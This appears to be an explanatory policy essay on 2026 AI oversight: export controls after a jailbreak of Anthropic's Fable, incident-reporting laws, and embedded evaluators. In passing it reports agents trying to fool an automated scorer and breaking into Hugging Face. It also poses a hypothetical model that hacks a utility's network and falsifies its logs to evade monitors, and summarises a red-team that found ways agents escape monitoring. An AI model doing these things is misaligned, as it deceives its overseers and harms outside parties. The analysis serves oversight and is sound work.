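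The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department then ordered the company to get approval before giving access to any foreign national, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone that night.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An Anthropic source said the demand was sudden and lacked detail, but an official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, then advising the administration, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

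The jailbreak seems like a weak reason for the suspension. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, states that every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, whom it asked to review the report, also thought the government had overreacted. Other security experts made a similar case in an open letter that Fortune (2026) described.

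Some of officials' other worries came from what Anthropic had told them. The company had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

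The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give officials more access to future models and their safeguards, and to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks. The suspension thus led to more disclosure, although Anthropic had little room to refuse.

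### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience that month is a clearer case of a developer revealing an ability and then facing a restriction. The company had let the White House preview what GPT-5.6 could do. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the release because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The model was not Critical by OpenAI's own measure. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

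On June 26, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The government restricted who could use the model. Its three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, differ in power and price, although Nolan later wrote that OpenAI had been forced to split the model into "restricted tiers". CAISI did further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and all three versions went on general sale on July 9.

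In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied having cleared the release: "No such permission is required or granted." The official described the order accurately, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that the process should not become "the long-term default".

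### The notice about Astra

When OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra in August, it had already decided to delay the release, so the government had little left to demand. There is no sign that officials imposed their own restriction.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials learned | Fable had a jailbreak; Anthropic had widened access to Mythos | It had "Mythos-like" abilities | It might have Critical cyber capability |
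| Who told them | Amazon and at least five other companies; Anthropic, about access | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What the government did | Imposed export controls | Asked OpenAI to limit the release to approved partners | Nothing publicly known |
| Effect on sales | Fable offline for 19 days | General sale 13 days after the preview | OpenAI chose the delay itself |

A developer that reports a danger along with a plan for dealing with it may keep control of the timing. But OpenAI gave up little by giving notice, because it already planned to wait. Its notice is therefore weak evidence that a company would volunteer the same finding about a model it hoped to sell the following week.

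### Why a developer might test less

A developer can lose sales by revealing a dangerous ability, and it can reveal only abilities it has looked for. The two delays in June give a rough idea of the possible losses. Suppose that showing officials a dangerous ability costs a developer 13 days of sales. If it says nothing, it loses no sales unless somebody discovers the ability after release, in which case the model goes offline for 19 days. If every lost day costs the same, the developer loses less on average by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below 68% (13 ÷ 19). A day of suspension probably costs more than a day of delay, because it interrupts customers who already depend on the model. If it costs twice as much, the break-even point falls to 34%. These two cases are too few to predict what the next developer would face.

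A developer that tests less, rather than hiding a result, can honestly tell officials that it knows of no dangerous ability. It can still run the tests but give the model fewer attempts or weaker tools, or stop once the results start to look worrying. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU-hours to attack its own safeguards before the GPT-5.6 preview. If it had used half as many, it would probably have found fewer weaknesses, and outsiders could not have known what it had missed.

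The classified benchmarks help with this because they let government testers find abilities that the developer never looked for. But the government can test only the models it receives, and under a voluntary framework, a developer that fears the result can withhold a model until launch.

Developers also have their own reasons to test thoroughly. They can't build safeguards against abilities they don't know about, and a customer may find what they missed, as Amazon did. But the temptation to test less is greatest for models that a company uses only internally, because customers can't examine them and outsiders are least likely to catch a mistake.

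### What would make disclosure cheaper

Predictable rules would let a developer know the consequences of a bad result before running the test. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of the action against Anthropic, according to 高. Officials could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and what happens afterwards, while keeping the benchmark questions secret.

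Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easy they are to obtain. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this might have limited the June dispute to a narrower technical question, although a government would want its own experts to check scores that developers give their own products.

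A developer loses less by waiting when its rivals must wait too, but the framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds if an open model becomes as capable as Mythos, because nobody can withdraw it after release. Developers of open models also complain that the White House largely left them out when it previewed the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published.

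A time limit reassures a company only if the company knows what happens when the time runs out, which the order doesn't specify. A stronger rule would let the developer release the model on day 31 unless officials gave written reasons for a longer review. Reviews can also run alongside a developer's own checks. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human testing before the general release of GPT-5.6, so the government's request may have delayed sales by much less than 13 days.

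In return for access, developers get expertise that they can't easily buy. Government testers may know from classified intelligence which attacks hostile states are attempting, and other officials take their judgement seriously. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which must have helped the company's case for putting the model back on sale. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate how they fix software flaws, so that the flaws a new model finds can be reported to the people who need to fix them.

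Developers also have reason to show officials a model early because officials may treat them more harshly after a surprise. OpenAI negotiated its restrictions before launch and kept some customers throughout, while Anthropic had hours to withdraw products already on sale. Yet Anthropic had also given notice and let the government test its safeguards. Early access made a surprise less likely but did not protect the company when one came. A safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a company from specified penalties if it meets stated conditions, could provide that protection. For example, a developer that had submitted a model for review could get a fixed period to repair a flaw found later, unless someone was already using it to cause serious harm.

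### A government with other interests

The government is also a customer, and it was in a dispute with Anthropic before Fable existed. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while the company wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware.

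Officials' treatment of OpenAI two weeks later partly supports that denial, since they appear to have judged GPT-5.6 by comparing it with Mythos. But they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. The difference might be due to the companies' conduct, the fact that Fable was already on sale, or the earlier dispute. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell. A developer in a contract dispute could reasonably fear that a frank test report would weaken its position.

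The NSA has its own conflict of interest because it both protects government systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Its staff could find a flaw during the 30 days and prefer to exploit it rather than have it repaired. The order calls for limits on what the government does with a model and what information it discloses, but the detailed terms aren't public. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully. After the summer's break-ins, a developer's lawyers would want to know whether test records given to one agency could reach prosecutors in another.

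National competition could bias officials towards leniency instead. The order lists "global AI dominance" among the administration's aims, so a model that puts the country further ahead of China may get an easier review than its risks warrant. Companies may also report a competitor's model in order to harm the competitor, and officials who act within a day have little time to check their motives. Amazon's call was probably not such an attempt, since Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, having put in at least $13 billion, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's frontier models.

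A developer risks less by showing a model to AISI, which has no power to stop the model's sale. The June directive would have blocked AISI's access too, because its British testers are foreign nationals. Conner notes that it is still unclear whether the new framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

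## Reporting laws and their confidentiality rules

Under the White House's voluntary framework, a developer can withhold a model until launch. Reporting laws instead require developers to disclose some kinds of information. The United States had a federal reporting requirement for about a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations (the individual calculations that chips perform during training) to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and how the model did in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry and makes it a crime for officials to leak what companies submit in confidence. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but never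 finished it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Three states have since written their own laws. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, was signed that July. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

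### The four laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
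| What they must report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Same, plus an annual independent audit | Serious incidents; under the Code, also safety frameworks and reports on each model |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office, part of the Commission |
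| How fast after an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity |
| What they may redact | In public documents: trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, including in audit reports | Sensitive details in public summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

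All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and require the developer to report it to the police or another suitable authority.

The EU's deadlines come from its voluntary Code of Practice, which describes how to comply with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign can show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act, but not within a fixed number of days.

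The state laws also give legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and California can fine one that doesn't. If a framework requires training to stop when a model crosses a threshold, continuing to train becomes a violation. A developer can avoid this liability by promising less or by keeping its more ambitious promises in another document. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

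### What counts as an incident

The states share one definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws define such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
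- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under this definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights, however dangerous the model, until someone was hurt. Anthropic considered this kind of theft serious enough to delay a training run.

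The break-ins of summer 2026 also fit the definition poorly. Nobody died at Hugging Face, so only the fourth event could apply. OpenAI's agents had tried for days to fool an automated scorer, which looks like deception, but a scorer is arguably neither a control nor a monitor. The developer would also have to conclude that the behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue either way. In the Australian Medicare website case, there was no public sign that the agent had deceived OpenAI, so California probably had no right to a report.

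The EU's criteria for reporting are broader. The Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, as incidents to report within five days, even if nobody has been injured.

### Who can read a report

The laws treat published documents differently from those filed with officials. Developers redact the published documents themselves. The states require them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years, but not to send it to the regulator. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the original New York bill would have given the attorney general access to the unredacted safety plan. The final text does not.

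Illinois gives an auditor access to everything it reasonably needs, but the developer can insist that the auditor read the documents on the premises and take no notes. The developer hires and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial stake in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. The state then receives a redacted copy of the audit report. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require audits.

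In Europe, the regulator sees more than the public does. Companies that sign the Code give the AI Office unredacted copies of their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, unless a national security law forbids it.

Filed documents get stronger protection. All three states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from public-records requests, though New York's exemption for the summaries cites the wrong section of its own law, which a litigant might try to exploit. Officials must also protect reports about internal use from intruders and limit access to staff with a "specific need to know" in California and Illinois, or to authorised staff in New York. These access and security rules don't expressly cover reports about models already on sale.

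The states can share reports with other agencies. Officials in California and Illinois must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, while officials in New York may do so but don't have to. Reports that reach a federal agency fall under federal records law, which has its own exemption for trade secrets.

European officials have a general duty of secrecy. The EU AI Act's *Article 78* requires them to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" to assess a risk or use their powers. They must secure what they receive and delete it once they no longer need it, which the state laws don't require. The duty also covers everything companies send under the Code, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. EU treaty law binds officials to secrecy even after they leave their jobs, which reduces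 the risk that an official will take secrets to a competitor.

An exemption from public-records requests does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the same report from the developer during a lawsuit. None of the state laws bars the use of a report as evidence or says that a developer keeps its privilege after handing over a privileged document. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which helps with the AI Office but doesn't bind an American court.

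### Models that never leave the company

The state laws clearly cover models that a developer uses only internally. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it is for sale, and they require developers to report incidents involving any such model. California and New York also require developers to state in each report whether the incident involved internal use.

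Large developers must also send regulators a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any other schedule. Developers must publish a particular model's risk assessments only when they release that model.

In Europe, developers' reporting duties before a model reaches the market are disputed. The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. According to *Recital 25*, this exemption is meant to support innovation and respect freedom of science. On a broad reading, a developer could test a model for months, watch it attack real companies and have no duty to report this to the AI Office, because the model was not yet on the market.

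Opponents of that reading point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial meant to gather data outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an unplanned escape.

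The Commission instead told MLex that internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. This broad reading fits an unreleased model that writes a company's code every day better than it fits a half-trained model in a hacking test. The coding model resembles a product in service, even though its only customer is the company, while the hacking test looks much more like research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty", and that the law would need updating if the broad reading turned out to be right.

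The dispute may matter less in the Hugging Face case than it seems, because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had gone on general sale two days before the break-in began. OpenAI could still argue that the copies in its test were part of a research project.

The Code partly fills the gap, because signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong incentive to argue that the Act did not apply.

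### One incident under all four laws

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion lets its staff use an unreleased model for programming. At 9 a.m. on March 1, 2027, its security team establishes that the model has broken into the office network of an Irish electricity company and falsified its own activity logs to hide this from the developer's monitors. Nobody is hurt and the power stays on. The developer concludes that the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

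| | First report due | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| New York | March 4, 9 a.m. | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use |
| Illinois | March 4, 9 a.m., to both the agency and the attorney general | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain statement |
| European Union | March 6, if the Act covers the model and the developer has signed the Code | What is known of the timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's role, corrective actions and root cause |
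| California | March 16 | The same four items as in New York |

A developer would probably report to California within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, because it would gain little by waiting another 12 days once it had told those two states.

The drawback of the short deadline is that early accounts are often wrong. OpenAI took 36 days after its first statement about Hugging Face to publish a fuller explanation of what its agents had been trying to do. The states let a developer amend its report but don't require it. The Code requires updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). If the invented developer resolved the problem on April 14, its final report would be due by June 13. Regulators in Brussels would therefore be more likely than those in Sacramento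 to receive a finding like OpenAI's, that impossible tasks make agents more likely to misbehave.

Suppose the model broke into the same network but left its logs alone. The developer would no longer have to report to the three states, because nobody was injured, the damage fell far short of $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer. The Code would still call for a report. The state laws do not require the developer to tell the electricity company in either version.

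The laws also leave room for argument about when the reporting period starts. In New York and Illinois, it starts when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and in California it starts on discovery. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not connect the attack to their agents until July 20. A strict regulator might count from one of those warnings, but a company whose staff misunderstood what they saw could argue that it had no reasonable belief at that point.

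### Do the laws make honesty cheaper?

When every developer has to report, none can be singled out as the only one that did. If lawmakers read that one company had five incidents, they could ask how many its rivals had, and a rival that had filed nothing would need to explain why. A legal duty to report also gives safety staff an answer to lawyers who advise against disclosing incidents.

Confidentiality probably helps more than the threat of a fine. In the earlier invented example, disclosing an incident cost a company $50 million and getting caught hiding it cost $200 million, so silence was cheaper as long as the chance of exposure was below 25%. Adding California's maximum fine to the cost of getting caught barely changes that:

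| Change to the example | Chance of exposure below which silence is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| A fine of $1 million for silence | 24.9% |
| A fine of $3 million for silence | 24.6% |
| Confidential reporting cuts the cost of disclosure to $10 million | 5% |
| A fine of 3% of $40 billion in revenue, or $1.2 billion | 3.6% |

A company with $40 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 13 minutes. The original New York bill allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Even a $30 million fine would lower the threshold only to about 22%. The European maximum of 3% would change the decision, but *Article 101* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and to consider the violation's seriousness and duration. A first late report is unlikely to bring a fine near that maximum.

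The state fines apply only to large developers. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for failing to do so. This spares small companies, but it also leaves the reporting duty almost unenforceable against a new competitor in a hurry.

Vague triggers weaken the duty further, because a developer that decides an event doesn't qualify doesn't have to report it or justify the decision to an official. The California and Illinois laws protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation or a serious danger, so an employee might still reveal a doubtful decision. New York's law has no such protection. A developer can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. To prevent this, the Code requires signatories to follow press reports, research and incident databases,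 and to give users a way to report problems. The state laws require a developer's framework to describe how it identifies incidents, but they set no minimum standard for monitoring.

Another Illinois bill would reward disclosure rather than penalise nondisclosure. As introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety plan and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This safe harbour is generous because it would cover a developer that was merely careless. It also rewards the wrong disclosure, because developers already publish safety plans and the bill's conditions for protection don't mention incidents, the information developers are most tempted to hide.

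### Filings and enforcement so far

California exempts the reports developers file from public-records requests, and it doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 1, 2027. Nobody outside the companies and the government can tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic reported the summer's break-ins to the state. The summary may not show this either, because the law covers so few companies that officials may have to leave out a lot to keep an incident anonymous. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

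No fine is publicly known under any of the four laws. New York has begun registering large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and can charge them $1,000 a day for operating there without registering.

MLex reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned the two companies after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. A misleading answer to such a request can itself lead to a fine. This gives the Commission some leverage over a company that never filed an incident report, though the company may still dispute whether the Act applies.

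The AI Office had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. After an agent compromised another company's systems, Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog." Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, told MLex that the office cannot keep a model off the European market and that its ultimate power is to fine. The Commission can ask a company to withdraw a model, but the Act's penalty for refusing is a fine.

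The office may also have too few people to read the reports it receives. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission, when they finished it in 2025, to expand the AI safety unit to 100 staff. A regulator that can't analyse a report still has to store it securely, so the developer bears the risk of a leak while the public gains little.

### The fight over preemption

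A Trump administration executive order sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. New York and Illinois passed their laws anyway. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress or a court could override one. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to give companies relief from state AI rules if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. That August, it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat developers as compliant if they had joined the EU's Code or signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month but said it would have preferred a federal standard. Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would let states go further than federal law in most areas.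 A developer gains more from having federal law override state law if it expects the federal rules to be weak, so its position depends partly on what it thinks Congress would pass.

These three laws are similar enough to weaken the usual argument for preemption, which is that companies can't follow 50 different laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as following the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The differences that cause extra work are mainly the deadlines, who receives the reports, and the Illinois audit.

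The states have also provided a way to merge their incident reports without preemption. Each state can designate a federal reporting rule at least equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits. But the states have had no general federal rule on reporting AI incidents to designate since Trump revoked the 2023 order.

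## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

A report to a regulator is the developer's own account of what went wrong. An evaluator embedded in the company could check that account against its confidential records and share only the conclusion with anyone else.

To confirm Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, an outside evaluator would need a list of the jobs running on the company's chips, an inventory of the chips to check that the list was complete, and enough familiarity with the code to recognise a pre-training run labelled as something else. A rival could learn a great deal from any of these, but the evaluator could study them all in Anthropic's offices and publish only one sentence, stating that the company had started no pre-training run above a certain size since November 30. That would answer the people who wondered online whether the delay was real. OpenAI's rivals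 could also have learned from a similar statement in October that its training had restarted, three weeks before the company told them.

But the evaluator has to be there often enough to catch cheating early. In the game with the invented payoffs, checking removes the temptation to cheat if it exposes a cheat before 80% of the year has passed. One three-week review a year would not be enough, because a developer could start cheating the day after the reviewers left and continue for 49 of the 52 weeks, or 94% of the year. Two reviews a year would expose it after about six months, which is soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh's model sets a stricter requirement, because in it a firm keeps whatever lead it gains in secret.

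### Anthropic's commitment

Embedding outside evaluators was the only one of the three steps in Amodei's September 2026 plan that Anthropic took on without waiting for anyone else. Under the plan, the evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. This last job goes well beyond the usual outside test, in which a developer gives evaluators access to a model shortly before release. METR, which Amodei named as a suitable evaluator, has complained that it did some of its early tests under non-disclosure agreements and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

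Amodei says Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. He also wants a federal law to require them at every frontier company.

"Employee-like" access can mean several things. A developer worried about theft gives few of its own staff access to a model's weights or full training recipe, so an evaluator with a typical engineer's permissions might be unable to tell whether a large run had stopped. An evaluator needs the access of someone who manages the chips to check a pause, and needs the agents' logs and the messages in which staff discussed them to check for misbehaviour. In OpenAI's case, those messages could have revealed the warning signs that staff saw in late May.

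### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

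- Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
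- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these groups and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would take the steps whether or not a law required them, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

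Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to Anthropic's, but its third layer, though similar, calls for much less. A company could satisfy it by inviting an auditor in once a year, since it does not require a permanent presence or employee-like access. The auditor would assess whether controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control was working as designed. The reports go to the board, so the government and rivals would not necessarily hear of a failure.

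None of the four layers concerns the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg presented the accord as a starting point the whole industry could accept. The accord's breadth is an achievement, because Meta had said very little about its own break-in that summer.

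Trump called the accord morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It could still have some legal force, because the FTC could treat it as deception if a company told customers it had outside audits but never arranged them.

### Terms that decide what an evaluator is worth

A company that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. Suppose four firms offer to do the work, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking or excusing a particular flaw. If an outsider assigns the firm, the flaw gets through 30% of the time. If the company can check with all four and hire the most lenient, the chance that at least one would let the flaw through is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Both the accord and Illinois's audit law let the company choose.

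Payment has a similar effect, since an evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer will hesitate to embarrass it. METR has traditionally refused payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Refusing payment protects its independence but makes it hard to staff permanent teams at half a dozen companies. Developers could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue, and a body that none of them controls could assign the evaluators.

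Publication terms matter most for a pause, because rivals cannot respond to findings they never see. A company has fair reasons to remove training methods and unrepaired security flaws from a report, but it should not be able to remove the conclusion or hide that it removed something. The arrangement for the investigators of the Hugging Face incident was workable because they could mark OpenAI's important removals. For a pause, the company and the evaluator could agree beforehand on a short statement for the evaluator to publish on fixed dates, whatever it finds, so that a missing statement would be a warning.

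Amodei wants evaluators to report incidents, which raises the question of who should receive the reports. The state laws put the duty to report on the developer, and an embedded evaluator could make that duty harder to avoid. A company whose staff misread the warning signs can argue that New York's 72-hour reporting period has not begun, but that would be hard to argue if an evaluator had explained the signs in writing. Having the evaluator report directly to the regulator would be a stronger safeguard, but staff might then stop speaking freely around the evaluator.

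Evaluators and companies will sometimes disagree about evidence that both have seen. METR and Anthropic did so in public over the threshold for automated AI research. A private dispute is harder to handle, because the company can end the contract. American securities law addresses the same problem in accounting. When a listed company dismisses its auditor or the auditor resigns, the company must announce this within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts, and the auditor states whether it agrees with the description. A similar rule for AI evaluators would discourage companies from dismissing one that had found a problem.

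### METR's three weeks at OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published on October 22, 2026, describes the most useful trial of these terms so far. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks with deep access testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found that agents had several ways to avoid monitoring and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when testing began.

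OpenAI now monitors every RL run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). This is a substantial change, but a promise limited to models at or above that level would not cover a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July hack.

The trial went well on access. Two people found serious gaps in three weeks, which suggests that a developer can learn something without admitting a large team. They also had much more time than the investigators of the Hugging Face incident.

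The publication terms also worked in practice, since METR was able to publish findings that embarrassed its host. But the report described the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and the public read it 93 days later. A delay is sensible for security flaws, because attackers, and possibly the agents themselves, could exploit a description of unclosed gaps. The same delay would be a serious defect in a report on a pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with safety research at half of full speed, 93 hidden days of racing would gain a firm more than six weeks. An evaluator could avoid this problem by publishing findings about security flaws and findings about a pause on different schedules.

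Once a time-limited review ends, the company is also left to report on its own fixes. An evaluator with continuing access could later check whether OpenAI still monitors every run, including those started in a hurry outside working hours.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones. The Federal Reserve also assigns permanent teams to big banks. The examiners read internal reports, question managers, and tell the bank what to fix.

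| | Outside evaluator under the accord | Examiner at a large American bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The company | A government agency |
| Who pays | Presumably the company | The agency, partly or wholly from compulsory fees |
| What they can see | Whatever the company agrees to show | By law, all of the bank's affairs |
| Who receives their findings | The company's board | The bank and the agency |
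| Who can force a change | The company itself | The agency |

Banks fund the OCC through fees but do not pick their examiners, though they have sometimes picked their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency with a reputation for leniency that Congress abolished after the financial crisis. If several bodies offered to certify evaluators, AI developers could similarly choose a lenient one.

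Banks can be frank with examiners partly because the law keeps what they share confidential. Examination reports, supervisory letters and a bank's overall rating are confidential supervisory information. This information belongs to the agency, and a bank generally may not publish even its own rating. A plaintiff who wants it normally has to ask the agency, which can oppose disclosure in court. Congress has also allowed banks to show privileged documents to their supervisors without waiving the privilege.

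This much secrecy works for banks because a regulator enforces the same rules on all of them, so no bank needs to know its rivals' ratings. A voluntary pause would need more disclosure, because each developer wants to know that the others have stopped. If the banking rules applied unchanged, an evaluator who discovered that a company had resumed training could tell only a regulator, which in most places does not yet have the power to act.

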